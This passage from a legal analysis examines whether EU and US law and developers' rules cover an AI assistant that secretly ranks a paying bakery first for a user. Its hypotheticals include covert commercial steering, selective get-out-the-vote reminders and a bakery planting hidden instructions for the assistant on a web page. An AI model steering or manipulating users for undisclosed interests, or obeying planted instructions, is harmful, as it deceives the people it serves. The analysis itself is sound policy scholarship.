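The Commission's 2021 draft of the manipulation ban was narrower, covering only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm, so Dana's loss of money wouldn't have counted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and unintended effects. The EU revised the Act in 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December, and the law firm CMS (2026) describes the rules on prohibited practices as otherwise generally unchanged.

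### Consumer law doesn't require a large loss

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, as the European Commission notes in its guidelines. Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care that consumers can expect from a trader and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A business materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have made.

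This test depends on how much the practice influences people, not on how much they lose. The assistant influences Dana a lot and she loses little, so her case is much stronger under this directive than under the AI Act. It also doesn't matter that the assistant only sends her to a shop and sells her nothing, because the Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo*, a 2013 case about a supermarket leaflet, that deciding to enter a shop is a transactional decision.

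The operator also conceals why B comes first. Under the directive, hiding commercial intent is a misleading omission if it is likely to change what the average consumer decides. Since 2022, the directive's list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances has included showing search results without clearly disclosing payment for a higher ranking, so nobody has to prove that the ranking changed anyone's decision. The operator could argue that this ban doesn't apply because Dana never typed a search and the assistant only included a list in her plan for the day, and a court would have to decide whether that difference matters.

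The operator's best defence is probably that the average consumer is reasonably observant and knows that free apps earn money somehow. That defence would be stronger if paid placement in assistants were common knowledge. It is weak when users pay for the assistant or its maker advertises it as working for them.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover Dana's case, though its wording seems to fit even better. It forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to decide freely, and it doesn't require any harm. But it applies only to platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and a private assistant that plans errands probably isn't one. It also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers, and a hidden commission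 on bread is a matter for consumer law.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It keeps the directive's main tests and list of banned practices. It is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that there is no timeline. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

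Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface, closing a gap left by the Digital Services Act (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The ban would probably cover the operator's list. But the proposal drops a broader ban, which the Commission had preferred in its own impact assessment, on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. That ban might have applied to the late-afternoon timing.

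The rule closest to Dana's case is Article 26, on software that can make contracts for consumers. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, consumers first using such an agent would choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. But if someone pays the agent's provider for proposing a contract, or the provider has any other conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, regardless of the setting she chose or the size of her loss.

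In the example, Dana's assistant only plans the trip and she buys the bread herself, so Article 26 might not apply. It would apply if the assistant could also order her loaf in advance. The assistant would then have to ask her each time it proposed a purchase from B for which the operator gets paid. If Dana takes ten seconds to answer, she loses slightly more than she does from the steer. The rule would help her more if operators gave up commissions to avoid the interruptions. William Fry expects the rule to favour agents funded by subscriptions, because they could act without asking when agents funded by commissions could not.

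An operator might avoid the rule by changing how it is paid. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the law firm Bristows has questioned whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment "for proposing" a contract. If it doesn't, bakery B could pay the operator for each loaf sold instead of each loaf suggested, though the operator might still have a conflict of interest.

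The proposal also doesn't settle what happens if bakery B manipulates the assistant itself, for example by hiding instructions for it on a web page. Dana would still end up at B, though the operator might earn nothing. William Fry notes that Article 10 concerns interfaces that deceive consumers, and that the general rules may apply only if an agent's decision counts as the consumer's own.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. An assistant that nudged Dana to keep using it could therefore break the rules even if she bought nothing. The paper leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

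### American law and the sum of small losses

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, trivial harm doesn't count, but a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The European Commission interprets the AI Act in the opposite way on small harms to many people.

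American courts have accepted this reasoning. The pest-control company Orkin had promised customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it. The increase brought in more than $7 million over four years from about 200,000 customers, or less than $10 a year from each. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the injury was substantial.

The operator's users lose even less each, but together they lose €15.6 million a year. They can't easily avoid a loss they don't know about, although the operator would point out that anyone can walk to A. Its better argument is that it gains ten times as much as its users lose, so if it passed on more than a tenth of that gain by making the assistant cheaper, they would be better off on average. The FTC might then find the practice fair, particularly as its statement gives little weight to subjective harms such as disliking being steered.

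A deception case doesn't require this calculation. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in a way that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show a large loss as well. Its staff have long told search engines to distinguish paid results from others. In a 2023 blog post on generative AI, they advised companies that people should know if an answer steers them toward a product because of a commercial relationship. Staff advice doesn't bind courts, but the 2023 advice closely matches Dana's complaint.

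State laws on AI manipulation mostly address more serious matters. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited AI systems that intentionally encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes, which would not cover steering someone to a particular bakery. A 2025 Utah law bars mental health chatbots from advertising a product in conversation unless they label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. That rule applies without proof of harm, but it does not cover a chatbot that plans errands.

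### What developers promise

Developers' own rules often go further than the law, but developers can change them at any time. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses people's reason. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, and selective framing meant to create a false impression as dishonest. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not make it work against its users.

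If Claude put B first because of a secret commission, it would fail the disclosure test however little Dana lost. But the constitution guides only the model, so the operator could let Claude write an honest list and then use its own software to move B to the top.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbid the assistant from steering users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis. They also forbid it from treating OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself. The ban on steering fits an assistant that learned in training to favour B, but it fits less well when a business instructs the assistant to promote B, because the agenda is then the business's.

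Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, by contrast, identifies capabilities that call for special precautions. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with harm expected on a severe scale. A bakery list involves nothing close to such stakes or harm. A model that reached the threshold could presumably steer Dana easily, but the framework isn't designed to prevent that.

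Rules on advertising come closest to covering the commission. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers, and not let them influence the answers. That would allow a labelled box for bakery B under the list, but not a paid position in the list. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its replies. That promise covers Anthropic's own service, but Dana's operator may be another company that uses the same model.

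Outsiders can easily check whether advertisements carry labels, but checking whether payment affects the answers is much harder because it requires changing who pays and examining many users' records. Google DeepMind tests for its threshold internally, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what it reports.

Anyone with access to a model can partly check whether it follows its developer's rules by instructing it to favour a product and seeing what it does. Salvi and colleagues in effect did this when they told chatbots using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others to sell particular books, and the chatbots did so effectively. The models were older than Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, so the experiment doesn't test that document, but it suggests that a developer's published principles may not stop a model from following a seller's instructions.

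### The bakery case under each rule

The table uses the original example, in which the commission is secret. For the developers' rules, it assumes that the assistant runs on the company's model or is the company's own product.

| Rule | Does it cover the steer? | Does the size of the loss matter? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Almost certainly not | Yes, each person's harm must be significant | Regulators |
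| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably not, since the assistant isn't a platform | No | Regulators |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably | No, but the influence must be appreciable | Regulators and courts |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Probably | No | Regulators and courts |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (proposed) | Only if the assistant can also buy the bread | No | Regulators and courts |
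| FTC, unfairness | Possibly | Yes, but small losses add up | The FTC |
| FTC, deception | Probably | No | The FTC |
| Texas law on manipulation | No | It covers only grave harms | State attorney general |
| Utah law on mental health chatbots | No | No | State regulators |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, if the model orders the list | Mostly not | Anyone, in part, by testing the model |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes for a learned habit, unclear for a business's instruction | No | Anyone, in part, by testing the model |
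| OpenAI's advertising rules | Yes, if payment changes the answer | No | Anyone for labels, hardly anyone for influence |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | No | Yes, harm must be severe in scale | Mostly the company itself |

### Should a ban require significant harm?

The best argument for a harm threshold is that it allows harmless design. An assistant has to put lists in some order and send reminders at some time, so a ban on all influence that changes behaviour would make every assistant suspect. The European Commission's guidelines list systems that the threshold keeps legal, including a music service that infers listeners' moods to choose songs, security training that tricks employees with fake phishing emails, and even a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking.

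A threshold also keeps punishment in proportion. A company that breaks the AI Act's ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Few people would want a fine that large for a list that impaired a choice as minor as which bread to buy. The Commission cites the size of the fines as a reason to interpret the ban narrowly.

Supporters' further argument, that a threshold makes it clear to businesses what they may do, is less convincing. The AI Act puts no figure on its threshold, and the Commission wants regulators to judge case by case. To apply the threshold, a business has to predict how much its users will lose, including users it knows little about. A duty to disclose payments would give businesses more certainty, because a business knows who pays it.

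The main objection is that harms below the limit can add up. If a law prohibited manipulation only when it cost a person €100 or more a year, an operator could legally take €99 from each of 10 million users, for a total of €990 million. A swindler who took €10,000 from each of 100 people would break the law, although the total would be only €1 million. The operator could also divide its steering among several companies, each of which stays below the limit. Training a system with penalties only for losses above the limit also gives the system an incentive to take a little from everyone.

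Consumer agencies already have to consider what small losses add up to. The European Commission expects the Digital Fairness Act to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). That is about €30 per person in the EU, and few people would go to court over that amount.

One solution is to add up the harm across all users, as the FTC does. This covers the operator's €15.6 million, but it also makes harmless products legally riskier as they become popular, since a quirk that costs each user a cent will eventually cost millions in total. The FTC's test limits this problem by also weighing the benefits. Another solution is to require a threshold of harm for the heaviest penalties but not for a rule on conflicts of interest. EU law already resembles this, because commercial steering that falls outside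 the AI Act may still break consumer law. For Dana's errand, that combination seems better than lowering the AI Act's threshold, because it targets the hidden euro without affecting the music service.

Consumer law applies only where someone is trading with a consumer, though. Suppose an assistant reminds only one candidate's supporters to vote, because its maker prefers that candidate. None of the people it reminds suffers significant harm, so the AI Act's ban probably doesn't apply. They aren't buying anything, so consumer law doesn't apply either, and a duty to disclose payments has no effect because nobody pays. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, but an assistant may not be either of these.
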